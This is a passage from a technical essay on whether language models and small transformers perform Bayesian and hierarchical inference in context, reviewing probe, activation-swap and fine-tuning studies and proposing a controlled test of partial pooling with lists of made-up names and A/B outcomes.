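Researchers can also recover a prior with many short prompts instead of one long continuation. The model is given some data and guesses the unknown quantity. A program then generates new data from that guess and puts them in a fresh prompt, and the two steps repeat. If each guess is a draw from the model's posterior, the guesses eventually become draws from its prior, whatever the starting point. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applied this procedure to GPT-4, with 100 chains of 12 steps for each question, including one about how long men live.

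The number of steps needed depends on how much data each prompt contains. If a model has a Beta(6,6) prior on a coin's bias and sees 10 flips per step, the influence of the starting value is multiplied by 10/22 at each step and is negligible after 12 steps. With 100 flips per step, about a quarter of that influence would remain after 12 steps.

The procedure assumes that the model is Bayesian, so it cannot test that assumption. It also assumes that the model draws its guesses at random from the posterior. In the 10-flip example, a model that always answered with its posterior mean would produce guesses with a standard deviation of 0.08, although its prior has a standard deviation of 0.14. The tester would conclude that the model was much more certain than it is.

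### What probes and activation swaps can show

A *linear probe* is a regression that estimates some quantity, such as the odds between two hypotheses, from the activations at one point in a network. Researchers fit the probe on some prompts and test it on others. If the probe succeeds, a weighted sum of the activations approximates the quantity, but the rest of the network may not use it. If the probe fails, the quantity could still be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

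An *activation swap*, also called patching, tests whether the output depends on certain activations. Researchers run the network on one prompt, save some of its activations, and insert them while the network processes another prompt. If the prediction changes to suit the first prompt, the inserted activations contain information that affects the output. But a swap transfers everything in those activations, so the change could come from something other than a posterior. Changing the activations enough can also disrupt the network, so researchers compare the result with the effect of inserting random numbers of the same size.

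With coins, swapping activations between prompts with 5 and 27 heads in 32 flips should change the predicted probability of heads from 0.18 to 0.82, or the reverse. A network that stored only its next prediction would pass this test. A better comparison would use prompts that lead to the same prediction with different certainty. Under a flat prior, 5 heads in 32 flips and 2 heads in 15 flips both give 6/34. After one more head, the correct predictions are 0.20 and 0.22, respectively. If the activations contain a posterior, swapping them should change how much the next flip moves the prediction.

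### Small transformers on tasks with exact posteriors

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* examines the internals of transformers that have roughly one to three million parameters and were trained on tasks whose posteriors are easy to compute.

In the first task, each sequence uses a new code that pairs 20 symbols with 20 others, one to one. The network receives some of the pairs and must predict the partner of a new symbol. After 15 pairs, five unused partners remain, and the correct prediction gives each a probability of 0.2. There are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible codes, so the network cannot memorize them.

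The second task uses hidden Markov models with five hidden states. The prompt begins with the model's probabilities, which are new for every sequence, and the network has to keep track of which state the process is probably in. The third task is regression with three coefficients and six examples. The errors were:

| Task | Measure | Average error in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Secret code | Difference in entropy | 0.003 |
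| Hidden Markov model, 20 steps as in training | Difference in entropy | 0.000075 |
| Hidden Markov model, 50 steps | Difference in entropy | 0.029 |
| Regression | KL divergence | 0.049 |

The match is very close, although the second figure is the best case. Another transformer of about the same size, trained for a comparison between architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov task. Because matching entropy is a weak test, the researchers also compared the full distributions. For the hidden Markov task, they report an average KL divergence of 0.00016 bits and an average total variation distance of 0.018. These numbers are inconsistent, since a distance of 0.018 implies a divergence of at least 0.0009 bits, but either would indicate a close match.

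The secret code requires little that is specific to Bayes' rule, since a network can solve it by crossing out used partners and dividing the probability equally among the rest. An LSTM did almost as well as the transformers on this task, with an error of 0.009 bits, but its error on the hidden Markov models was 0.41 bits. Success on the hidden Markov task is better evidence of Bayesian inference because the network has to combine uncertain observations while tracking a state that keeps changing.

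The researchers describe a computation in three stages. The first layer gives each symbol its own direction in the activations. The middle layers then concentrate attention on the possibilities that remain. The last layers use a smooth curve to encode how uncertain the prediction should be. Several experiments suggest that these parts are important. Removing any layer increased the error more than tenfold on the secret code task, and one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than any other. In the hidden Markov task, a transformer trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits over 20 steps, but 1.79 bits over 50.

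The evidence that these stages carry out Bayes' rule is weaker. To show that symbols have separate directions, the researchers report an average similarity (absolute cosine) of 0.052 between the vectors for different symbols, compared with 0.082 for random vectors with 192 dimensions. But random vectors with that many dimensions should average about 0.058, so there is almost no difference. In the secret code, the correct uncertainty depends only on how many pairs the network has read, so a curve ordered by uncertainty is also ordered by position in the prompt. Removing a layer shows that the network needs it, but not what it computes. Mohammadpour and Franke used more specific interventions, in which they changed one quantity and predicted the size of the effect.

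The paper limits its claims to inference that eliminates hypotheses or tracks a hidden state. In the hidden Markov task, the prompt gives all the probabilities that a hierarchical model would have to estimate. The researchers leave hierarchical models to future work.

### Four requirements for a Bayesian decision maker

Tests on larger language models also need a task with an exact answer. Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which a model recommends flights to a user. In each of five rounds, the model chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It then learns which flight the user preferred. The user gives each feature a fixed weight between −1 and 1, and a Bayesian program, the *assistant*, infers these weights from the user's choices.

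Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each language model on the assistant's recommendations, a method they call Bayesian teaching, and another copy on the user's true choices. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined these copies, mainly those of Google's Gemma 2 9B. They set four requirements. The model must act like the assistant, represent the same beliefs, use those beliefs, and compute its recommendation from them in the right way. The main results were:

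| Requirement | Measure | Tuned on the assistant | Tuned on true choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | Same recommendation as the assistant | 84% | 69% |
| Representing | KL divergence of decoded beliefs from the assistant's | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Using | Correct response to inserted beliefs | 77% | 52% |
| Computing | Gain in agreement from applying the assistant's formula to decoded beliefs | 2 points | 9 points |

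The original model agreed with the assistant about as often as chance, or one time in three.

**Acting.** Shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly change how often either tuned model agreed with the assistant. When the assistant-tuned model disagreed, it tended to favor the assistant's second choice, giving it an average probability of 52%, compared with 17% for the third. The other tuned model gave them 48% and 26% on average.

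The assistant picks the user's preferred flight only 81% of the time in the fifth round, yet the model trained on its recommendations matched the user's true choices more often than the model trained on those choices. This result is consistent with the log-loss identity. The identity implies that training on true choices would also lead to Bayesian probabilities in the best possible outcome, but fine-tuning on limited data may not reach that outcome. A true choice often depends on preferences that the conversation has not yet revealed, which makes it a noisier target than the assistant's recommendation.

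Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes to estimate the assistant's beliefs about each weight after four rounds. The beliefs became readable between layers 15 and 25 of 42. Compared with a uniform guess, which would have a divergence of 0.62 to 0.77 depending on the feature, the probes recovered much of the belief from both tuned models and very little from the original one. But the model's recommendation probabilities were no closer to the assistant's in conversations where the probe read the beliefs more accurately, so it remains unclear whether the beliefs affect the recommendation.

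To test whether the model uses its beliefs about a user's preferences, the researchers averaged the activations from the 500 conversations with the strongest evidence for a preference, such as a liking for long flights. In a new conversation, they blended the model's activations equally with this average. They then gave the assistant the same altered belief and checked whether the model changed or kept its recommendation when the assistant did the same. A model that never changes its recommendation scores 50%. The assistant-tuned model scored 77%, and random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

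This is good evidence that the inserted activations matter, but it is only partial evidence that the model uses beliefs as Bayes' rule requires:

- The change had to cover 33 tokens and eight layers. In a preliminary test, it produced the required new recommendation 82% of the time, but only 24% of the time when it covered five tokens.
- Averaged activations can contain more than a belief about one weight. They may also contain information about which kinds of flight the user chose.
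- In the upper layers, probes could still read the beliefs, but changing them no longer affected the recommendation.
- The effect was smaller in Llama 3.1 8B and close to chance in Qwen2.5 7B.

The 52% for the model tuned on true choices is also hard to interpret, because the researchers selected the layers and tokens for the assistant-tuned model. The other model might use its beliefs at different layers or tokens.

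**Computing.** To test the last requirement, the researchers applied the assistant's formula to the decoded beliefs. For the assistant-tuned model, the results agreed with the assistant 86% of the time, barely more than the model's own 84%. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the assistant-tuned model does about as well as its beliefs allow and that the other model fails to use some of what it represents.

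Swapping beliefs between the models gave a similar result. Inserting the assistant-tuned model's beliefs into the other model raised that model's score on the intervention test from 52% to 61%. The reverse swap lowered the assistant-tuned model's score from 77% to 61%. Better beliefs therefore explain part of the difference in their scores.

However, similar accuracy does not show that the network uses the assistant's formula, since another computation could give the same recommendations. The result also differed for Qwen, where the formula raised agreement by 7 points for the assistant-tuned model and 6 for the other. There is no sign that Bayesian teaching improved the step from belief to recommendation in the Qwen models.

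One can update a posterior after every round or combine all the evidence at the end, and the result is the same. In another experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues tested which method the model uses by blocking some of the attention between tokens, so that only one method was possible. Agreement with the assistant fell from 84% to 68% when the model could only combine the evidence at the end, and to 56% when it could only update round by round. The model therefore seems to rely more on combining evidence from the whole conversation, although neither method alone accounts for its full performance.

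All these results describe abilities that fine-tuning added, so they don't show what an ordinary pretrained model does with a prompt. Each conversation also has only one user, so the experiments don't test whether the model pools evidence across users.

### Two circuits for predicting a Markov chain

In smaller networks, researchers can trace which connections produce a prediction. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* does this for two-layer transformers trained on a fixed list of Markov chains with 10 symbols. The researchers found two main circuits by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed.

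One is an *induction head*, a pair of attention steps. In the first layer, each position copies the symbol just before it. In the second layer, the network finds the positions just after earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages the symbols there, which gives the frequency with which each symbol followed the current one. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) had reported this circuit in transformers trained on new chains. Those transformers first predicted from overall symbol frequencies, then switched rapidly to predicting from the frequencies of symbols that followed the current one.

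The later parts of the network have to convert frequencies into posterior predictive probabilities. For example, if the current symbol has occurred once before, followed by X, the frequency of X is 1, but its posterior predictive probability under a flat prior is 2/11, or about 0.18.

The other circuit identifies which chain on the list produced the sequence. It turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector, averages the vectors over the sequence, and uses the average to retrieve the chain's probabilities. This closely resembles Bayes' rule. If all chains are equally common, the log posterior of chain *k* is a sum with one term for each pair:

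$$\log p(k\mid s_0,\ldots,s_n)=c+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log T_k(s_{i-1},s_i)$$

Here *T<sub>k</sub>*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that chain *k* moves from *a* to *b*, and *c* is the same for every chain. But an average doesn't show how many pairs went into it. If the pairs favour one chain over another by an average of 0.1 bits each, the odds are 2 to 1 after 10 pairs and about 1,000 to 1 after 100, but the average is 0.1 bits in both cases. To compute the right odds, the network needs to get the length of the sequence from somewhere else.

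Linear probes and vector swaps both support this account. The probes indicated that the averaged vector represents the posterior over chains rather than the counts of pairs. When the researchers took the vector from a sequence generated by chain B and inserted it into a sequence generated by chain A, the transformer predicted with chain B's probabilities.

Which circuit a network develops first depends partly on how quickly it learns each one. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks began to memorize before an induction head could form. Near that number, either could happen first, even in networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, with the same data and architecture. The prior a network appears to have can therefore depend on these learning speeds as well as on the data.

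The two circuits also treat contexts differently. An induction head uses only what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, so it doesn't pool evidence across contexts. The chain-identifying circuit does, because what followed A helps identify the chain, which changes the prediction after B. But it can do this only for chains stored in the weights, so partial pooling in a new group requires a different mechanism. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) defines a task suitable for testing this, in which the probabilities after a long context vary around those after a shorter one. The Bayesian prediction then combines the counts for the long and short contexts, much as the language programs of the 1980s did.

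### When more layers help

Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, ask when a deep transformer has an advantage over a one-layer network if both can pass the same total amount of information between tokens. They model each layer as a measurement of the unknown coefficients in a regression. A one-layer network has to fix all its measurements in advance, while a deep one can base each new measurement on earlier results.

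With a normal prior, choosing the next measurement based on the first result does not help, because the posterior covariance does not depend on the observed outcomes, as in the earlier formula for *V<sub>j</sub>*. In experiments, deep and one-layer networks had approximately the same error.

Raj and Reddy then designed a prior in the form of a tree. Each path from the root passes through eight two-way branchings and determines the coefficients. A good strategy measures the first branching, uses the result to find the next one to measure, and so on, as in 20 Questions. On this prior, the deep transformers had lower errors than the one-layer ones and than the best fixed set of measurements the researchers could find. They still did worse than a simple hand-written strategy of following the branches.

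To check that the deep transformers adapted their measurements to the prompt, Raj and Reddy swapped the *keys*, the part of the computation that determines what the next layer measures. They took keys from a prompt with one path and inserted them while the network processed a prompt with a different path. The error rose sharply if the two paths separated near the root and the swap began in an early layer, but hardly changed if the paths were close together or the swap began in a later layer. This pattern rules out a network that takes the same measurements for every prompt.

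The tree prior involves no pooling, since each prompt contains a single set of coefficients, but the theory suggests that depth might matter for hierarchical inference when both the group mean and the spread are unknown. If only the group mean is unknown, all the quantities in the normal hierarchical model are jointly normal, and the posterior variance does not depend on the observations. If the spread is also unknown, the observations affect the variance and the right amount of pooling, so a network could do better by first estimating the spread and then weighting the contexts. Raj and Reddy did not test this case, but this explanation would fit Feder and Urbanke's results, in which two-layer transformers did well only at middle values of the spread and eight-layer transformers did well at all of them.

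## Designing a test of partial pooling for a pretrained model

Coda-Forno and colleagues showed that earlier tasks in a prompt can change what GPT-3 expects from a new one, but all their machines came from one distribution with a fixed spread. A test of partial pooling also has to vary how much the contexts differ and check whether the model relies more on the other contexts when they are alike. The proposed design below does this with lists of As and Bs, and its probabilities are calculated rather than measured.

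### Two prompts with the same share of As

Each line of the prompt contains a made-up name and an outcome, A or B. Ten names appear ten times each, in random order. Near the end, an eleventh name appears once, with the outcome A. The last line repeats that name and stops before the outcome:

```
dax: B
fep: A
...
zib: A
mur: B
zib:
```

In the *alike* condition, each of the ten names has 2 As and 8 Bs. In the *different* condition, two names have only As and eight have only Bs. Both lists contain 20 As in 100 lines, and the new name's record is the same in both. But a single A for the new name is almost conclusive evidence about its other outcomes in the *different* condition and almost no evidence in the *alike* condition.

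The earlier formula gives the predicted probability of another A as (1 + *m*κ)/(1 + κ), where *m* is the group's mean and κ is the strength of pooling. If *m* is 0.2, this probability is 0.24 for κ = 20 and 0.93 for κ = 0.1. The alike list favours κ = 20 over κ = 0.1, and the different list favours the reverse, each by more than ten trillion to one.

A full Bayesian prediction averages over κ. Suppose the reference starts with equal probabilities for seven values: 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. After the alike list, 97% of the posterior is on 30 and 100. After the different list, 82% is on 0.1 and most of the rest on 0.3. The averages and the main rivals are:

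| Predictor | Alike | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, seven values of κ | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Hierarchical, exponential prior on κ with mean 1 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Complete pooling | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| No pooling, flat prior | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Fixed *m* = 0.5 and κ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Copying the name's last outcome | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Only the hierarchical predictors make different predictions in the two conditions. Both treat *m* as known. With a flat prior on *m*, the two predictions in the first row would rise by about 0.02.

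### Bags of marbles

The idea comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in 1955 imagined a stack of bags of marbles. If every bag opened so far was all black or all white, one black marble from a new bag suggests that the whole bag is black. The belief that each bag has a single colour is an *overhypothesis*, general knowledge that determines which specific hypotheses are plausible.

*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) showed that a hierarchical model can learn such beliefs from data. The model used the exponential prior in the table and a flat prior on the average colour. Given ten all-black and ten all-white bags of 20 marbles each, plus one black marble from a new bag, it predicted that 99% of the new bag's marbles would be black. When the 20 earlier bags were mixed, each between 10% and 40% black, it predicted more white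 than black after the same single black marble. An alternative model with fixed hyperparameters predicted 75% black in both cases.

Their two cases also differed in the overall share of black marbles, which was one half in the uniform bags and one quarter in the mixed ones. Complete pooling would therefore also have given different predictions for the two cases. Keeping the share of As at 20% removes this alternative explanation.

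People make similar inferences. In a 1983 study by Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that most of the tribe was brown-skinned, but estimated that a much smaller share was obese. Participants already knew that weight varies within populations, so the study shows that people have such overhypotheses, but it doesn't show how they learned them.

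In a study of learning, Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds names for four kinds of object, each with its own shape. When the children later saw one object of a new kind and chose among three others, they picked the one with the same shape 70% of the time (65% in a replication), compared with 33% expected by chance. Children of that age do not normally show this preference for shape.

Wurgaft and colleagues point out parallels between this research on "learning to learn" and in-context learning. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) shows why the prompt must include an example from the new context. Cacioli trained small transformers, with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters, on sentences in which every made-up noun had its own shape. The models always preferred the right shape to a wrong one for nouns seen in training but were at chance for new nouns. Cacioli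 concludes that they failed to form the overhypothesis.

That conclusion does not follow from the test as Cacioli describes it. Each item presented a new noun and two possible shapes, with no example of the object. A learner who knew that nouns have fixed shapes would still have to guess which shape this one had. The single A for the new name avoids this problem.

Kemp and colleagues also suggest a harder version. A learner sees all-black and all-white bags, then one green marble from a new bag. Its next prediction shows whether it expects every bag to have one colour or expects only black bags and white bags. The equivalent of the green marble here is a third outcome, C, which appears only once, next to the new name. If the reference gives C an average share of 2%, the predicted probability of another C is 0.91 for κ = 0.1 and 0.07 for κ = 20.

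### Why the lines must be in random order

If the list gave all ten outcomes for one name before the next, a model could distinguish the conditions without using the names. In the different condition, 18 As come directly before another outcome for the same name, and that outcome is always A. A rule based only on what followed earlier As, with a flat prior, would therefore predict A with probability 0.95 after the new name's A, compared with about 0.15 in the alike condition. Ordinary induction heads could produce these predictions, even though they resemble the results of hierarchical inference.

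Mixing the lines removes this clue, because neighbouring outcomes then usually belong to different names. The same rule would predict about 0.2 in both conditions. The new name's A should also appear a few lines before the final line, so that a preference for repeating the latest outcome is not mistaken for learning about the name.

This design would not rule out a more sophisticated shortcut, in which the model looks up how often an A for some name was followed by an A the next time that name appeared. This always happened in the different condition and happened about one time in nine in the alike condition. The shortcut would use evidence about how much contexts differ, but would not combine it as Bayes' rule requires. Giving the new name more outcomes would distinguish the shortcut from hierarchical inference. After four As, the hierarchical prediction for κ = 20 rises from 0.24 to 0.33,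 while the shortcut still predicts about 0.11.

### How much evidence to supply

The difference between the conditions should depend on how the observations are divided among the names. Kemp and colleagues calculated this for 64 marbles from single-coloured bags. Drawing one marble from each of 64 bags reveals nothing about how uniform the bags are, and two marbles from each of 32 bags reveal the most. For the A and B lists, the reference with seven values of κ predicts:

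| Names | Observations per name | Alike | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.91 |

With two observations per name, the list in the alike condition has four names with one A and one B, and six with two Bs. With one observation per name, the two conditions have the same list, so the data carry no information about κ and the prediction depends only on the prior. The exponential prior predicts 0.68 for this list and the other prior predicts 0.49, although their predictions differ by only 0.01 on the full list in the different condition. These short prompts are therefore best for estimating a model's prior.

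An intermediate condition would test whether the model infers how much names differ or only detects that each name always has the same outcome. If five names have no As and the other five each have 4 As in 10, the overall share of As is again 20%, and the reference predicts 0.44.

The test would be weaker if the model forgot earlier lines, and some of the models that Gupta and colleagues tested behaved as if they used only the last few flips. If a model uses only the last eight lines of a mixed list of ten names, including the new name's A, those lines contain on average about two pairs of outcomes for the same name. The difference between the conditions would then shrink from 0.70 to between 0.1 and 0.2, even if the model pooled correctly. If the model used only two or three lines, the difference would almost disappear. Using five names instead of ten helps because each name then recurs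 about twice as often.

### A checklist of controls

Names and formats need care because a pretrained model has seen so much text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Listing individual outcomes avoids asking the model to interpret phrases such as "2 in 10". It also keeps the task to one name and a two-valued outcome, which helps because accuracy can fall quickly as the number of inputs grows.

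Kapatsinski could use new tokens as names because fine-tuning taught GPT-2 how to use them. A test that uses only the prompt needs names made from existing tokens. The tester should first check that the model gives similar predictions after each name when the list is empty, then assign the names to roles at random.

Labels can also bias answers. Coda-Forno and colleagues did not name slot machines I or U because those letters influenced GPT-3's choices. Their regression prompts stated that each machine used a different function. In a test of pooling, a sentence like that gives information about κ, so the instructions should not mention whether the named groups are similar.

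These changes to the full lists then check for particular errors:

| Change | Hierarchical prediction | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the new name's single A | 0.2 in both conditions | A difference unrelated to learning about the new name |
| Reassign the ten names to the lines at random | About 0.2 in both conditions | Use of something other than the names |
| Ask about an old name in the alike list | About 0.2, whether its latest outcome was A or B | Short memory |
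| Ask about an all-A name in the different list | About 0.99 | Failure to keep track of names |
| Swap A and B throughout | The same probabilities, with the letters swapped | Preference for a letter |
| Give the ten names between 0 and 4 As each, 20 in total | 0.22 in place of 0.21 | Reaction to identical counts |

Removing the single A makes the test resemble the unseen-context test of Feder and Urbanke, in which only other contexts can help.

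The last row addresses a flaw in the alike list, where every name has exactly two As in ten outcomes. If each outcome had an independent 20% chance of being A, fewer than 1 in 100,000 lists of ten names would come out this way. A reader could reasonably infer a quota of two As per name. The new name would then have one A left among its next nine outcomes, so the right prediction would be 0.11. Uneven counts, such as 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, make a quota implausible and barely change the hierarchical prediction.

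### Models and probabilities

The main measurement is the next-token probability of A after the final name, divided by the total for A and B. The tester should also record that total, because if most of the probability goes to other tokens, the model is probably not processing the list as intended. For each set of counts, averaging over many random orders of the lines reduces the effect of their order. The unit of analysis is the list, because even thousands of predictions from a few lists share the same names and chance features.

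It makes sense to compare a base model, trained only to continue text, with its instruction-tuned version. A chat format can push the instruction-tuned model towards its single best guess, so the tester should also give it the bare list without that format, if the software allows it.

As in other tests of in-context inference, reasoning and code must be off, which rules out some of the strongest models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, provides no log probabilities and has no setting without reasoning. Users can still switch reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface for calling Claude with OpenAI's software ignores requests for log probabilities, and Claude 5 models reason by default.

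If a provider hides the probabilities but allows answers without reasoning, repeated sampling can estimate them. With 1,000 one-letter answers, the estimate for an A with probability 0.2 would have a standard error of 0.013. That is precise enough to separate 0.21 from 0.34, and far more precise than the main comparison needs. But every control requires more sampling, whereas open-weight models give the probability directly from one forward pass.

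### Fitting the prior on held-out conditions

The model's prior on κ is unknown, so a fair test has to fit one for the hierarchical predictor. But if the tester fits κ separately in each condition, the predictor can match almost any result. For *m* = 0.2, every prediction *p* between 0.2 and 1 corresponds to κ = (1 − *p*)/(*p* − 0.2). Even if the model ignored the list and always answered 0.6, κ = 1 would fit perfectly in both conditions.

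The solution is to fit one prior with few free parameters to all conditions, and to test it on conditions not used in the fitting. A tester could estimate the mean and standard deviation of the prior on log κ from the lists with one or two observations per name, then test the fitted predictor on the longer lists and the intermediate condition. Holding out random prompts from the same conditions would be a much weaker test, since even a table of average answers would do well on them.

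The tester should give the rival predictors the same opportunity. Suppose a model predicts 0.49 after the lists with one observation per name. A hierarchical predictor with seven values of κ fits this, and so does a rival with κ fixed at about 1.7. On the longer lists, the rival still predicts 0.49, whereas the hierarchical predictor gives 0.21, 0.44 and 0.91 in the alike, intermediate and different conditions. The tester can score each predictor by the average KL divergence from the model's probability to the predictor's, in bits, which avoids the noise of comparing with single outcomes.

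In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) fit priors to token probabilities. They first ran their method on artificial data with a known prior. In one experiment, they then gave small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked which of 26 alphabet shifts had encrypted them. The strings gave no evidence for any particular shift, but each model still preferred some shifts to others, and the method summarized those preferences as a prior. A pooling test also needs a check on artificial data, using simulations of a hierarchical learner and each rival with realistic noise added, to see whether the fitting procedure identifies which learner produced the data.

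Cheng and colleagues state that they do not assume the models are Bayesian. Their prior is a surrogate that compactly describes the models' systematic preferences. A tester can fit such a prior even to a model that copies or guesses, so a fitted prior supports the hypothesis only if it also makes accurate predictions on conditions left out of the fitting.

### What the failures would look like

If the model makes the same prediction in both conditions, the likely cause depends on the value. Values near 0.2 suggest complete pooling, or that the model ignored the new name's only observation. Values near 1 suggest copying. Values in between could come from a fixed prior, a very short memory, or a mixture of copying and overall frequency. Testing the model on the old names helps to separate these explanations, because a model with a fixed prior would still predict those names well, while one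 with a very short memory would follow their latest outcomes.

A model could also respond in the right direction by the wrong amount. In the coin tests of *BayesBench* (2026), smaller models' predictions were often too close to one half, and larger models' were often too extreme. If a model doubled the correct log odds, its predictions here would be 0.07 and 0.99 instead of 0.21 and 0.91. If it halved them, they would be 0.34 and 0.76. A single scaling factor, fitted along with the prior, can account for such an error. Every rival gets one too, but scaling cannot create a difference between the conditions where a rival predicts none.

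If the difference appears only when the lines are grouped by name, the model is probably following sequences of outcomes. If the difference remains after the tester randomly reassigns the names, either the model must be using some other feature of the list or the tester made a mistake in generating the lists. A difference that appears for the letters A and B but not for other labels would suggest that the model learned something about lists of those letters.

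Ku and colleagues recommend caution in interpreting failures, using the distinction in cognitive science between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, the behavior observed on a given test. A model may fail because of the prompt's wording, so the tester should try several formats but fix their number in advance. Otherwise, the tester could keep trying formats until one produced 0.21 and 0.91, which would prove little.

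### What the comparison cannot settle

Even a well-controlled test compares the pretrained model with only one hierarchical model, the one the analyst chose. The pretrained model's predictions may reflect a different process, such as a quota, a bias that drifts down the list, or a hidden rule that links the spelling of a name to its outcome. They may also reflect a grouping of names into types. Kemp and colleagues describe a hierarchical model that forms such groups and learns, for example, that shape is consistent among solid objects and material among substances. With two all-A names and eight all-B names, a model with two types would make much the same predictions as one with a small κ, so the design could not distinguish them.

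A mismatch with the reference therefore doesn't rule out Bayesian inference about some other process. But that alternative supports the hypothesis only if it also predicts the pretrained model's behavior in new conditions, with the same limits on fitting.

There may also be no correct reference to compare the model with. Feder and Urbanke note that their argument depends on training sequences drawn afresh from a stable family of sources, and they expect the match with a Bayesian predictor to fail where pretraining data lack this property. Ordinary text contains few lists of made-up names with As and Bs, so training may have done little to shape the model's predictions for such lists. Ku and colleagues argue that a Bayesian model can still be informative about a system that only approximates it, because the system's deviations from the Bayesian model show what needs explaining.

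### Results that would count against the hypothesis

The design still allows one prediction without a fitted prior. As κ rises, the different list becomes steadily less probable relative to the alike list, and the predicted probability of another A also falls. For a given *m*, any prior that allows more than one value of κ must therefore give another A a higher probability in the different condition than in the alike condition. A reliable difference in the opposite direction would contradict every hierarchical predictor of this kind.

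Equal predictions are compatible only with a prior that fixes κ, or one so concentrated that a hundred lines barely change it. If a model keeps track of the old names, retains information from early lines and still gives nearly equal predictions across the formats chosen in advance, it does not infer how much these contexts differ. It could still be Bayesian, updating its estimate for each name from a fixed prior, so the result would be evidence against hierarchical inference in particular.

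A difference in the right direction would still count against the hypothesis if no single prior could account for its size. That would be so if the prior fitted to the short lists predicted the longer lists no better than a fixed κ, or less well than the shortcut that looks up a name's next outcome. The model's predictions would then depend on how much contexts differ, but not in the way a hierarchical model's do.
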